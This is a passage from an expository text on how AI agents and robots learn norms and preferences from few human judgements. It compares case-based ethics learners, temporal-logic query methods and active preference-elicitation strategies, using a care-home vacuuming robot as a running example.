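If the 18 cases were unrelated, the program would need 18 verdicts, just as the corridor robot needed 16 for its table of 16 situations. It needs fewer because its clauses contain only minimums. An option that wins by some margin must also win by a larger one, so if the worker should try again when moderate harm is at stake, it should also try again when severe harm is at stake. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to assign verdicts to 18 cases, but only 175 satisfy this restriction. A program that chose its own questions would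 still need at least eight answers to be sure of identifying the right one.

The people who picked the cases reduced the number of verdicts from eight to four. Given the restriction, four particular verdicts are enough to determine the rule that MedEthEx learned, and three of them are those on the antibiotic, the rumour and the surgery. The ideal fourth case is a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous and who risks moderate harm but loses no benefit. The chemotherapy patient comes close, but he risks both harm and the loss of a benefit. As a result, the four verdicts used settle only 16 of the 18 cases. The other two involve harm without any lost benefit, and the program guessed "try again" for them. This seems sensible, but none of the four verdicts supports it.

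So the experts acted almost exactly like Goldman and Kearns's helpful teacher. Someone who took the 18 cases in random order would have needed about 15 of them, on average, to see all four ideal ones.

The count also leaves out the judgements needed to score each case. Before the program can use a case, somebody has to decide whether a man who denies his cancer is refusing autonomously, and whether dying a few months sooner is moderate or severe harm. I'd guess most clinicians find those questions harder than the final verdict. Anderson and colleagues planned for this with an interface that questions the user and turns the answers into scores, using knowledge that ethicists had supplied in advance.

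The verdicts came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The team chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other applied fields, and it used only cases with a consensus. Four verdicts could represent the profession's view only because someone had already checked, or assumed, that its members agreed.

### Adding features as cases arrive

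A later program, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), starts with no features, so its designers don't need to know the relevant ones beforehand. An ethicist enters a case, says which option is better and names the features that matter. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or a finer scale to tell them apart.

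In the care home, a nurse might say "yes" to vacuuming at ten on Monday and "no" at ten on Tuesday, though the robot recorded the same facts both times. When asked what differed, she says that a doctor was on her rounds, and the robot adds doctors' rounds to its vocabulary. A robot running a binary search over start times could not have added this feature. But GenEth detects a missing feature only when two judgements of the same recorded facts conflict, so if the doctor visits once a month, it might take a long time to detect this one.

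The main worked example is a car that can take over from its driver. Six cases produced five features: avoiding collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. In one case the car should leave the driver alone because he is speeding to a hospital, while in another it should take over because he is far over the limit for no apparent reason. The learned principle has five clauses, and Anderson and Anderson admit that it does not cover every situation such a car might meet.

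None of the six cases set lane-keeping against human safety, which leaves a gap in the principle. It makes an option preferable if that option is better for staying in lane or better for preventing harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to miss a pedestrian. Having the car take over would be better for lane-keeping, and leaving the driver in control would be better for preventing harm, so the principle ranks each option above the other, which GenEth treats as a tie. One more verdict would repair the principle, but someone would have to notice the gap before the car met such a case.

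To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatments, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program in 123 of 140 cases (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 cases (85%).

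This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 60% of the questions were cases the program had already learned from, and only about eleven were new. Even if those eleven had been a random sample, a perfect score on them would rule out only error rates above about 24%, with 95% confidence, by the formula (1 − ε)^q. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatments, the dilemma that MedEthEx had learned from four verdicts.

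Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, later ran principles supported by cases on a simulated and a real eldercare robot. This application is close to that of a robot in a care-home corridor.

### Rules about the order of events

MedEthEx and GenEth evaluate single decisions, but some norms concern sequences. For example, an agent can't tell from a snapshot of the corridor whether it is following the norm "Once the doctor has started her round, don't vacuum until she has left." Roy and Huang's method learns such norms.

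They write the rules in linear temporal logic on finite traces. A trace is a finite sequence of steps, each listing the events that happen in it. The logic adds four main operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds at every step from now on.
- p U q: q eventually holds, and p holds at every step until then.

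The doctor's norm then becomes G(round → (¬vacuum U leaves)), where ¬ means "not". This formula also requires the doctor to leave eventually, which a nurse would be unlikely to mention.

The learner begins with a few traces that a person has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It lists every formula up to a certain size, keeps those that agree with the labels as its version space, and takes a smallest one as its working hypothesis. It then picks a rival from the version space and looks for a trace that one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects. It searches through short traces and, if necessary, works out step by step what each formula still requires of the rest of the trace, until it reaches a point where one formula is satisfied and the other is not. The person sees only this trace and answers "yes" or "no".

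Roy and Huang call this a distinguishing query. The answer rules out either the hypothesis or the rival, along with every other formula that disagrees with the answer. If the hypothesis is ruled out, the rival replaces it. If no trace separates the two, they are two ways of writing the same rule, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.

Their example is a robot that carries objects. The user wants a delivery to follow each pickup, with no other pickup in between:

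G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

The user accepts a trace with a pickup and then a delivery, and rejects one in which both happen at the same step. When asked whether anything required is missing, the user replies that the object should be delivered after a pickup. This hint, which is also a form of query, makes the learner search first among formulas that imply it. Later, the learner's hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a later delivery but allows further pickups first, and the rival formula is the true rule. The learner shows the user the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", which the hypothesis accepts and the rival rejects. The user says "no", so the rival becomes the hypothesis. The whole run takes 16 yes/no labels, including the two initial ones, compared with 20 without the hint.

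### Twenty labels and millions of formulas

Roy and Huang tried the method on 36 rules. Twenty concerned arbitrary sequences of three events, and 16 concerned small simulated worlds: an office, a taxi, and two rooms with a key and a locked door. Each run began with ten labelled traces. The version that compares all rivals never returned a wrong rule. Without hints, it needed an average of 6.2 further questions for the arbitrary sequences and 2.5 in the simulated worlds.

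The table breaks down the runs on arbitrary sequences. The size of a rule is the number of events and operators in it, with a negated event counting as one. The last column is the logarithm of the column before it.

| Size of the true rule | Mean number of labels, with range | Mean number of formulas generated | log₂ of that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 (10–13) | about 200 | 8 |
| 3 | 11.4 (10–13) | 1,000 | 10 |
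| 5 | 15.7 (10–20) | 55,800 | 16 |
| 6 | 18.6 (14–22) | 536,000 | 19 |
| 7 | 20.9 (13–32) | 3,944,000 | 22 |

Some runs generated as many as 5.1 million formulas, for which the lower bound is log₂ of 5.1 million, or about 22 labels. Only rules of size 7 produced millions of formulas, and they took an average of 20.9 labels, including the ten initial ones, which is close to the bound. The overall average of 6.2 questions is much lower mostly because it leaves out the initial labels and covers rules of all sizes.

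The averages can still fall slightly below log₂ of the number of formulas, because the bound depends on the number of distinct norms and many formulas express the same norm. The simulated worlds contain even more duplicates. For example, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and later delivered" agree on every ride the taxi can make, since it can't deliver someone it never picked up. In these worlds, the learner discarded around 300 equivalent formulas per run without asking any questions.

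The bound also allows for lucky runs, and Roy and Huang tested only four rules of size 7. One run needed 13 labels and another needed 32. Their proof guarantees only that the learner asks fewer further questions than there are different rules in the class, which is the same worst case as for the bedroom doors. The good results therefore depend on the kinds of rules they tested, which follow patterns that engineers use in practice.

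The learner needs a lot of computation to keep its questions few. In one test that allowed formulas one symbol longer, it had to generate 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. But increasing the number of candidates from 5.1 million to 31.4 million adds less than three bits of uncertainty, which about three well-chosen questions can resolve. For a care home, the extra computation is worthwhile because memory costs less than a nurse's time.

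It is less clear that a nurse could give the answers, since the teacher in all these experiments was simulated. A person would have to read perhaps twenty artificial sequences of events in a row and say whether each was acceptable. One wrong label would permanently remove the true rule from the version space. Roy and Huang leave a study with human users and unreliable labels to future work. They also gave the learner the size of the true rule to within one symbol, which nobody could do for an unwritten norm.

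### Learning whose things are whose

Tan and colleagues did have a person instruct a real robot, though only in a demonstration. Their system learns rules that forbid an action under certain conditions, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means the robot must not throw away anything someone owns. The conditions come from a short list of properties the robot can perceive or estimate, including an object's owner, colour and location. The robot may do anything the rules don't forbid.

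The figure of one example applies to direct instruction, where the example is a whole rule put into words rather than a yes/no answer about one object. When someone tells the robot a rule, it adopts the rule at once, unless earlier examples contradict it, in which case it narrows the rule. Tan and colleagues reason that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may leave out "while I'm using it", but would have mentioned everybody's belongings if they had meant them.

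The robot can also generalise from judgements about particular objects. In the demonstration, a user forbade a Baxter robot to pick up three blocks that belonged to people and allowed it to pick up one unowned block. The robot inferred from these four judgements that it must not pick up anything with an owner, and it refused when the user next asked for an owned block. The allowed block was essential, because the three prohibitions alone also fit the rule "never pick anything up". The robot already knew who owned each block.

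Simulations give a better idea of how accuracy grows with the number of examples. Tan and colleagues set out 20 coloured blocks, five without an owner and five for each of three people, and chose one rule for each of three actions. One rule depended on whether anyone owned the block, another on whether a particular person owned it, and the third on its colour. With verdicts on all 20 blocks and full knowledge of who owned what, the learned rules classified 99.5% of cases correctly, but this didn't test whether the robot could generalise to new blocks. Accuracy was 94.5% with verdicts on half the blocks and 78.7% with verdicts on a quarter. A robot that learned nothing and assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%.

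Five verdicts per action closed about half the gap between knowing nothing and performing perfectly. When verdicts were few or ownership was uncertain, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones, even when they gave the right answer for most blocks. For example, a rule about red blocks and a rule about one person's blocks can give the same answer for every block the robot has seen.

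In another test, the robot had to collect or throw away all 20 blocks, and the simulated instructor corrected each mistake. The robot made about 6.3 mistakes per task. Without learning, it would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing things away. Each task gave the robot 20 judgements, however, because it also recorded its own prediction as correct whenever the instructor said nothing, which happened about 14 times per task. A person in that role would have had to watch every move. Some corrections also included the owner's name.

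### What made the small counts possible

All these systems use a handful of terms relevant to the verdict: three duties, five features of driving, a few events, or an object's owner, colour and place. They also limit how a rule may combine the terms. These two restrictions allow one verdict to settle many cases that nobody has judged.

A robot can sometimes learn a norm from few judgements even with a large vocabulary. Suppose the corridor robot knows ten yes/no facts instead of four, and the norm still has the form "permitted if this and this hold". If a nurse describes one situation in which vacuuming is fine, the robot can change one fact at a time and ask whether it is still fine. Ten questions then identify the norm, whereas learning a separate verdict for every combination of the ten facts would take 1,024. An unnecessary fact therefore adds only one question as long as the rule stays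 simple, but leaving out a necessary fact can make the norm impossible to learn. This gives designers a reason to include features they are unsure about when the robot can choose its questions. When it has to learn from whatever examples come along, as Tan and colleagues' robot did, each added feature also gives it another way to learn the wrong rule, such as one based on an object's colour instead of its owner.

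## How should the agent choose which cases to ask about?

Some norms can't be written as a list of conditions, because people weigh one consideration against another. Care-home staff may put up with some noise for a clean corridor, but not with a lot of noise for a slightly cleaner one. To follow a norm like this, the robot has to learn how much each consideration matters. Researchers have studied how to choose questions most closely for this kind of problem, usually with one person's preferences instead of a group's norm. The mathematics is the same, but the counts below are per person.

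### Weights and choices

The usual model describes each option by its scores on d features (d is now the number of features, not the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension). A person's utility for an option x is a weighted sum of its scores:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

The robot has to learn the weights w. Doubling all of them leaves every ranking unchanged, so researchers fix the scale, for example by making the weights add up to 1.

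In a pairwise comparison of options A and B, people don't always pick the one with the higher utility, particularly when the two are close. The logistic model of choice captures this:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

Here β measures how consistent the person is. With β = 1, the person picks each option 50% of the time when the utilities are equal, and picks the better option 73% of the time when they differ by one point and 95% of the time when they differ by three.

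The linear model only ranks options, so the robot also needs to learn the lowest utility that people will permit. The model can't express an absolute prohibition, because enough cleanliness would outweigh blocking a stretcher. Designers would have to keep such prohibitions as separate rules.

### What one answer rules out

If the nurse prefers A to B and makes no mistake, then w · (A − B) > 0, where the dot means multiplying each feature's weight by the difference in its scores and adding the results. The weights that satisfy this lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the answer rules out all weights on the other side. With two features, the possible weights form a line segment, which each answer cuts at a point, and with three they form a triangle, which each answer cuts along a straight line.

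Suppose the robot scores cleaning plans from 0 to 10 for quiet and for cleanliness. Let w be the weight on quiet, so 1 − w is the weight on cleanliness. At first w could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Plan A (quiet, clean) | Plan B (quiet, clean) | A is better if | Nurse picks | Values of w left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4 | 4, 8 | w > 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 7, 2 | 5, 8 | w > 0.75 | B | 0.5 to 0.75 |
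| 8, 3 | 5, 8 | w > 0.625 | A | 0.625 to 0.75 |

This is binary search again, so seven questions would locate w to within 0.01, compared with around 200 random ones whose cuts fall evenly along the segment. Many random pairs make no cut. If the scores are independent, one plan beats the other on both features in half of all pairs, and the robot can predict the answer to those pairs without asking.

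How much the choice of cases matters depends on whether the agent needs to predict answers or to recover the weights behind them. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that an agent which doesn't choose its comparisons can learn efficiently to predict further answers of the same kind. But for many distributions of cases it can't recover the weights, even if every answer is correct. An agent that chooses its comparisons can do both. In the corridor, if none of the pairs the robot is given divides the range between 0.625 and 0.75, it can predict every answer about such pairs without knowing where in that range w lies.

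### Asking about close calls

The simplest way to choose a question is to take the robot's current best estimate of the weights, ŵ, and ask about the pair of options it finds hardest to separate. The robot minimises

|ŵ · (A − B)|,

which is the difference in utility between the two options. Such a question cuts through the middle of the remaining weights if ŵ is in the middle.

With more than two features, many pairs tie under ŵ, but they are not equally useful. If the remaining weights form a long, thin sliver, a lengthwise cut halves its area but leaves it just as long. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) therefore choose a cut that passes through a central point and runs across the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. They also keep the two options a fixed distance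 apart, because identical options would tie and teach the robot nothing. Even so, their method can stall when they require high precision.

Close calls are also the questions people are most likely to get wrong. If the nurse's true weight on quiet is 0.7 and she follows the logistic model with β = 1, she has an 83% chance of giving the first answer in the table, but only a 60% chance of giving the second and a 65% chance of giving the third. Her chance of giving all three is 32%.

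### Why volume removal can pick questions nobody can answer

A robot that allows for mistakes shouldn't discard weights outright. It can keep a probability for every possible w and, after each answer, multiply that probability by the chance that a person with weights w would have given the answer. The total then drops below 1, and the size of the drop is the "volume" the answer removes. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes the choice of question as maximising the smaller of the two volumes that the possible answers would remove. A closely related version maximises the expected volume removed, which for two options is

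1 − P(A)² − P(B)²,

where P(A) and P(B) are the robot's own predictions of the answer, averaged over all the weights it considers possible. The maximum is 1/2, which the robot reaches whenever it regards the two answers as equally likely.

The robot may find both answers equally likely because it doesn't know what the nurse wants, or because she has no basis for choosing. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same option twice removes the maximum volume. Each answer then has a probability of one half whatever the weights are, so either answer halves the probability of every possible set of weights. This removes half the volume, but once the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, they are the same as before.

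Bıyık and colleagues argue that robots using volume removal have learned in practice because their search for the best question usually gets stuck on one that is merely good. The questions can still be nearly impossible to answer. In their example, a household robot doesn't know how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. To split the range in half, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

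### Information gain and easy questions

Information gain, which Bıyık and colleagues use instead, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the weights equals

H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w).

The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be, given her own weights. A good question has a high first term and a low second term, so the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

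Suppose the robot thinks that the nurse's weight on quiet is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and that β = 1. Here are three questions it could ask:

| Plan A (quiet, clean) | Plan B (quiet, clean) | Chance of a correct answer | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | no correct answer | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
| 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 96% | 0.5 | 0.76 bits |

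Volume removal rates all three equally. Information gain strongly favours the last, where the plans differ so much that either kind of nurse would find the choice easy. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that the gain from each further question should tend to shrink as the robot learns.

The agent can use that decline to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, subtract it from the information gain, and stop when the result is not positive for any question. They prove that this is optimal if the robot's objective includes only information gain and the penalty, but somebody first has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of a nurse's time.

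The tests used 100 simulated users with random weights, in four settings that included a driving simulator and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. Information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal in all four. When users had to pick one of the two options, they gave between 2.8 and 3.5 wrong answers on average with information gain and between 5.1 and 6.0 with volume removal. An "about equal" option reduced the errors under both methods. Information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Much of its advantage over volume removal in ease of answering therefore comes from avoiding a fault of volume removal that random questions don't have.

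Real people then answered 30 questions each, 15 from each method in mixed order. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks, and twelve worked with a physical Fetch robot. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later paper from the same group, reports the same pattern. The 2019 user study had no group that answered random questions, so it can't show how many fewer human answers the method needs than random selection.

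The method also depends on the logistic choice model. It favours extreme contrasts because the model predicts confident answers to them. But a nurse shown a spotless corridor where nobody sleeps and a filthy one where everybody sleeps may find both unacceptable, and the agent may learn little from her answer about the ordinary plans between them.

### Asking only what could change the decision

Information gain measures everything the robot learns about the weights, including knowledge that makes no difference to what it does. Suppose the home has only three possible plans: early morning, with scores of 2 for quiet and 9 for cleanliness; mid-morning, with 6 and 7; and afternoon, with 9 and 3. Early morning is best if w, the weight on quiet, is below 1/3, afternoon is best if w is above 4/7, and mid-morning is best in between, so the robot only needs to know which of these ranges contains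 w.

Minimax regret builds on this. The regret of plan x under weights w is the utility the robot loses by choosing x instead of the best plan:

R(x, w) = max over y of u_w(y) − u_w(x).

The robot doesn't know w, so it finds the largest regret each plan could have under any of the remaining weights and picks the plan with the smallest maximum. Before any questions, the maximum is 7 points for early morning, 3 for mid-morning and 6 for afternoon, so it picks mid-morning.

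The three answers in the first table differ greatly in how much they help with this choice. After the first, w is at least 0.5, and the afternoon plan can lose at most half a point. The second halves the range of w but leaves the maximum regret at half a point, because it doesn't rule out any values between 0.5 and 4/7, where the decision is uncertain. The third reduces the regret to zero. A robot that chose its questions to reduce regret would have asked for a comparison of the mid-morning and afternoon plans right after the first answer, and finished in two questions.

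Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this idea to sequences of decisions. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities and earns a reward that depends on the situation and the action. Their agent knew the probabilities but had only upper and lower bounds on the rewards. It asked yes/no questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the bounds. To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplied the gap between the bounds by how often that situation and action would come up, either under its current policy or under the rival policy that could outperform it by the most given the bounds, and picked the reward with the largest result.

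On 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards (ten situations times five actions), the agent found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average. It needed fewer than 100 to prove that its policy was optimal. By then 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of the gaps. A version that always asked about the widest gap reduced the uncertainty to 15.6% but found good policies more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, when the agent had asked about only 12% of the combinations.

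Regan and Boutilier simulated all the answers without errors and did not compare their method with random questions. Their results show that a robot can act well with little information about what people value, but they do not show how many questions a real person would have to answer.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each set of weights is, so the robot may ask questions to guard against weights that almost certainly no nurse has. A guarantee for one set of plans also may not hold for another, as Zilberstein and colleagues point out. If the home buys a quieter vacuum cleaner that makes an evening plan possible, the robot may have to start asking questions again.

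### Aiming at behaviour instead of weights

An agent whose options will change needs something between knowing the exact weights and knowing the best plan today. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define what it means for two sets of weights to be alike. Their function f(w, w′) is high when w and w′ lead to similar behaviour, for example when they rank the same plans in the same order. The robot then picks the question Q that maximises

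average over answers of [ average of f(w, w′) ],

where w and w′ are two sets of weights drawn independently from what the robot would believe after hearing the answer. In other words, it looks for the question that will leave the remaining candidates in closest agreement about what to do. Computing this directly would mean redrawing the weights for every possible question and answer, but Ellis and colleagues rearrange the formula so that one sample from the robot's current beliefs is enough.

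Suppose one of the robot's features is how long it blocks the lift, but it will only ever work on a floor without one. If it chooses questions by information gain, it may still ask about that feature's weight, because reducing uncertainty about any weight counts. If f is defined over plans for the robot's own floor, the weight doesn't affect any ranking, so the robot never asks about it. An earlier method by Wilde and colleagues also avoids such unnecessary questions by comparing the best behaviours under two plausible sets of weights, but the robot must be able to work out the best behaviour for any weights it considers.

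Ellis and colleagues tested their method on tasks where the agent learned in one setting and had to apply the result in another:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, most of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- In a feeding task, the agent learned where to hold a spoon with one simulated robot arm and then had to use another.
- In a text task, it learned what makes a good comment from a Reddit forum about pets and applied this to a forum about philosophy.

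The method did better than information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85%. Simulated respondents gave all the answers, and about 95% of these agreed with the true weights. Even the Reddit task used random weights to stand for people's views on writing.

The comparison favours the new method in two ways. Ellis and colleagues scored the agents on the same similarity measures that the new method's questions targeted. They also gave the new method examples from the second setting, which information gain did not have. Part of the improvement therefore comes from knowing where the agent will be used. Someone designing a care-home robot usually knows that, so the advantage is real, but it would shrink if the robot moved to a home nobody had anticipated.

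### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues compared chosen questions directly with random ones and also reported the number of judgements from real people. They wanted to learn how people weigh six results of a system for allocating donor hearts: years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. Participants compared two sets of results and chose one or answered "too close to call".

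Their lower bound uses the same counting argument as log₂ N. To find the weights to within a distance ε, the robot must distinguish roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights. Each question has three possible answers, so Q questions produce at most 3^Q sequences of answers, and Q must be at least about (d − 1) log₃(1/ε). For six features and ε = 0.05, that is about 14 questions, ignoring a constant. The table shows how this and other bounds grow when the number of features doubles.

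| Method and type of utility | Bound on questions, up to a constant | Growth from d = 6 to d = 12, at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, linear utility | at least d log(1/ε) | about 2 times |
| Ge and colleagues' binary search by feature, linear utility | at most d log(d/ε) | 2.3 times |
| Zilberstein and colleagues' method, linear utility | on average at most d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) | 5 times |
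| Any method, utility known only to rise with each feature | at least exponential in d | about 46 times |

The last row is for a slightly different task, finding the best result for two people together. It shows that without the linear model, each added feature multiplies the number of questions instead of adding a few.

Zilberstein and colleagues' method first asks up to 30 questions that cut through the centre of the remaining weights. If those don't reach the target, it switches to a list of millions of candidate results, built so that the person's favourite has the same proportions as their weights. It asks the person to rank a small sample by pairwise comparisons, rules out the other candidates that can no longer be the favourite, and repeats.

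In simulations with six features and error-free answers, choosing questions at random did not reach the target precision within 250 questions. Cutting through the centre took up to about 50 questions, and the combined method took fewer. The random version updated its estimate of the weights in the same way as the cutting method, so the difference between those two came from the choice of questions. Ge and colleagues' binary search needed about as few questions as the combined method, but its errors grew faster when the simulated answers became unreliable. These simulations don't guarantee a fivefold saving with people, and in some studies of other tasks, chosen questions did worse than random ones.

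With 26 real participants from academic communities, the combined method took an average of 39.8 questions per person, ranging from 17 to 74, or around 1,035 judgements in total. The learned weights then predicted 75.8% of participants' answers to ten new random comparisons each, or 80% excluding comparisons they found too close to call. Most of the errors were near-ties. The 80% rises to 93.6% if a prediction counts as correct whenever the model's utilities contradict the person by no more than 0.1. These results exclude another 22 people, nearly half of those who started, who gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. That dropout rate may be the most important number in the study for a robot that depends on busy staff. The study had no group of real participants who answered only random questions.

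The study also supports asking people about overall results instead of individual cases. Earlier surveys asked which patient should get priority, whereas Zilberstein and colleagues asked which results the whole system should achieve and had a computer find a policy to achieve them. In simulations on historical data, their policy reached 95% of the utility that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for current US rules. The robot could likewise ask the manager how many woken residents a week a clean corridor is worth, then work out the schedule itself. This would suit goals such as quiet and cleanliness, but many norms are about the act rather than its results. For example, if staff think it disrespectful to vacuum outside a dying person's room, the robot won't learn that by asking about weekly totals.

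## Does the form of the question change how many are needed?

Most of the questions so far had only two possible answers. An agent can also ask someone to pick from a list, put options in order, correct a plan, give a reason or state the whole rule. Each of these answers can convey more, so the agent usually needs fewer of them. But these answers take longer to give, and people leave things out when they state a rule. In one set of simulations, rankings reduced the number of questions by 85% but the estimated answering time by only 42%.

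### What one answer can convey

If a question has A possible answers, one answer conveys at most log₂ A bits. The lower bound on the number of questions needed to tell N norms apart therefore becomes

q ≥ log₂ N / log₂ A.

The table applies this to questions about four plans or four facts, with 1,024 possible norms.

| Form of question | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Fewest questions for 1,024 norms |
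|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: "May I vacuum now?" | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Choice: "Which of these four plans is best?" | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Correction: the robot proposes one of four plans, and the nurse accepts it or names another | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Verdict with a reason: "yes", or "no" and which of four facts is to blame | 5 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Ranking: "Put these four plans in order" | 4! = 24 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Ranking, plus a line below the last acceptable plan | 24 × 5 = 120 | 6.9 | 2 |
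| Rule stated in words | no fixed number | 10 (all there is to learn) | 1 |

Ranking four plans gives about as much information as five pairwise comparisons, the number needed to sort four items in the worst case. Neither a ranking nor a set of comparisons shows which plans are permitted, but a line drawn across the ranking to separate permitted plans from forbidden ones does. The line also helps the agent learn how strong a norm is, since a plan far below it is presumably a worse violation than one just below it.

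An answer conveys the maximum information only if every possible answer is equally likely. Suppose the robot proposes the plan it thinks best and has a 70% chance of being right, with the other three plans equally likely. A correction then conveys 1.4 bits on average instead of 2. Or suppose the robot asks the nurse to rank four hours of the morning when it already knows that later is always more acceptable. It can predict the order, so it learns only where the line falls, which conveys at most 2.3 bits.

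Asking someone to state the rule saves the most yes/no questions when there are many possible norms. "From what time may I vacuum?" replaces three yes/no questions if there are eight possible start times, and the equivalent question about the evening quiet time replaces eleven. This assumes that the nurse can state the rule correctly and that the robot understands her.

### Rankings save more questions than time

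Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, compared labels, choices and rankings on a task that resembles learning a norm: separating words with positive connotations from words with negative ones. Existing software turns each word into a list of 300 numbers, x, based on how people use it in text. The learner has to find weights θ that put positive words on one side of a boundary and negative words on the other. In several datasets of words and images, people's ratings rose roughly in a straight line with the distance from such a boundary. The response model therefore gives each word the score

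score(x) = a θ·x + b + noise,

where a and b are constants for the dataset. If someone has to pick the most positive word from a set, the probability that they pick word i is

P(i) = exp((a/σ) θ·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp((a/σ) θ·xⱼ),

where σ measures the noise and the sum runs over all the words in the set. With two words, this is the logistic choice model from the previous section, with β = a/σ. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the top word, then the best of those left, and so on.

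Long rankings are rarely perfect under this model. If four cleaning plans are one point apart and β = 1, a nurse has a 64% chance of picking the best one but only a 31% chance of putting all four in the right order. The learner can still use an imperfect ranking because it doesn't treat the order as certain.

The annotators in the learning experiments were simulated. For each word, the program drew a score from a normal distribution whose mean and spread came from a published dataset. The learner chose sets of words by information gain, adding one word at a time to limit the computation. The table shows how many questions the learner needed to classify 75% of non-neutral words correctly. The last column gives the number of questions multiplied by the estimated time per answer.

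| Form of question | Seconds per answer | Questions to 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and draw the line | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

These counts are high because the learner had to find 301 weights, one for each number and one for the position of the boundary. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of questions that is proportional to the number of weights divided by log₂ A, so a robot with six features should need far fewer.

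The form of the question mattered more here than the choice of words. Rankings of randomly chosen words reached 75% accuracy after 315 questions, whereas labels needed about 1,300 even when the learner chose the words. Rankings needed fewer questions partly because each one labels four words. The 191 rankings contain 764 labels, and the order of the words supplies the rest of the information. In a second simulation, which used people's ratings of landscape photographs, rankings needed 84% fewer questions than labels to reach 63% accuracy.

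The number of questions alone would make rankings look much better than choices, but the two take about equally long in total. This is why Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also count annotation time. Their learner picks the form of question and the size of the set that maximise

R = information gain / expected seconds to answer.

To estimate how long each type of question takes, researchers timed 101 people recruited online on sets of two to eight words. For a set of k words, the fitted times were 4.01 + 0.63k seconds for picking a word and −0.32 + 4.41k seconds for ranking the set. Each additional word therefore added about seven times as much time to ranking as to picking. The best set size for picking was three words. Picking from ten words needed fewer questions than picking from three but took more time overall.

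Rankings of ten words had the highest estimated rate. When the form and size of question were chosen by this rate, learning took over 57% less time than with labels alone. That figure combines simulated answers with response times that were partly measured and partly extrapolated. Nobody in the timing study ranked ten words or labelled just one. The ranking should take about 44 seconds, and the 4.4 seconds for a label matches the average of the two fitted lines at one word (k = 1).

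The timing study also suggests that people find ranking harder. Checks with obvious answers, such as "happy" against "sad", left data from 83 participants for picking and only 63 for ranking. The simulations did not include tired or careless annotators. Participants also saw the words on a screen, whereas a nurse who has to remember four spoken descriptions of a corridor would probably take longer and make more mistakes. With a different set of assumed response times, which may be closer to her situation, the best question was a choice between two words.

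### Questions written by a language model

A language model can write questions as needed, so an agent's designers don't have to prepare a list of cases or a set of features. Li, Tamkin and colleagues ran an early test of this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). Each participant answered GPT-4's questions for up to five minutes. The model then read the transcript and predicted how that person would judge new cases.

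The 388 participants each worked on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, what a valid email address looks like, or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The bread task is the closest to learning a norm, although it measures one person's moral views and not a group's standard. GPT-4 asked questions in one of three forms:

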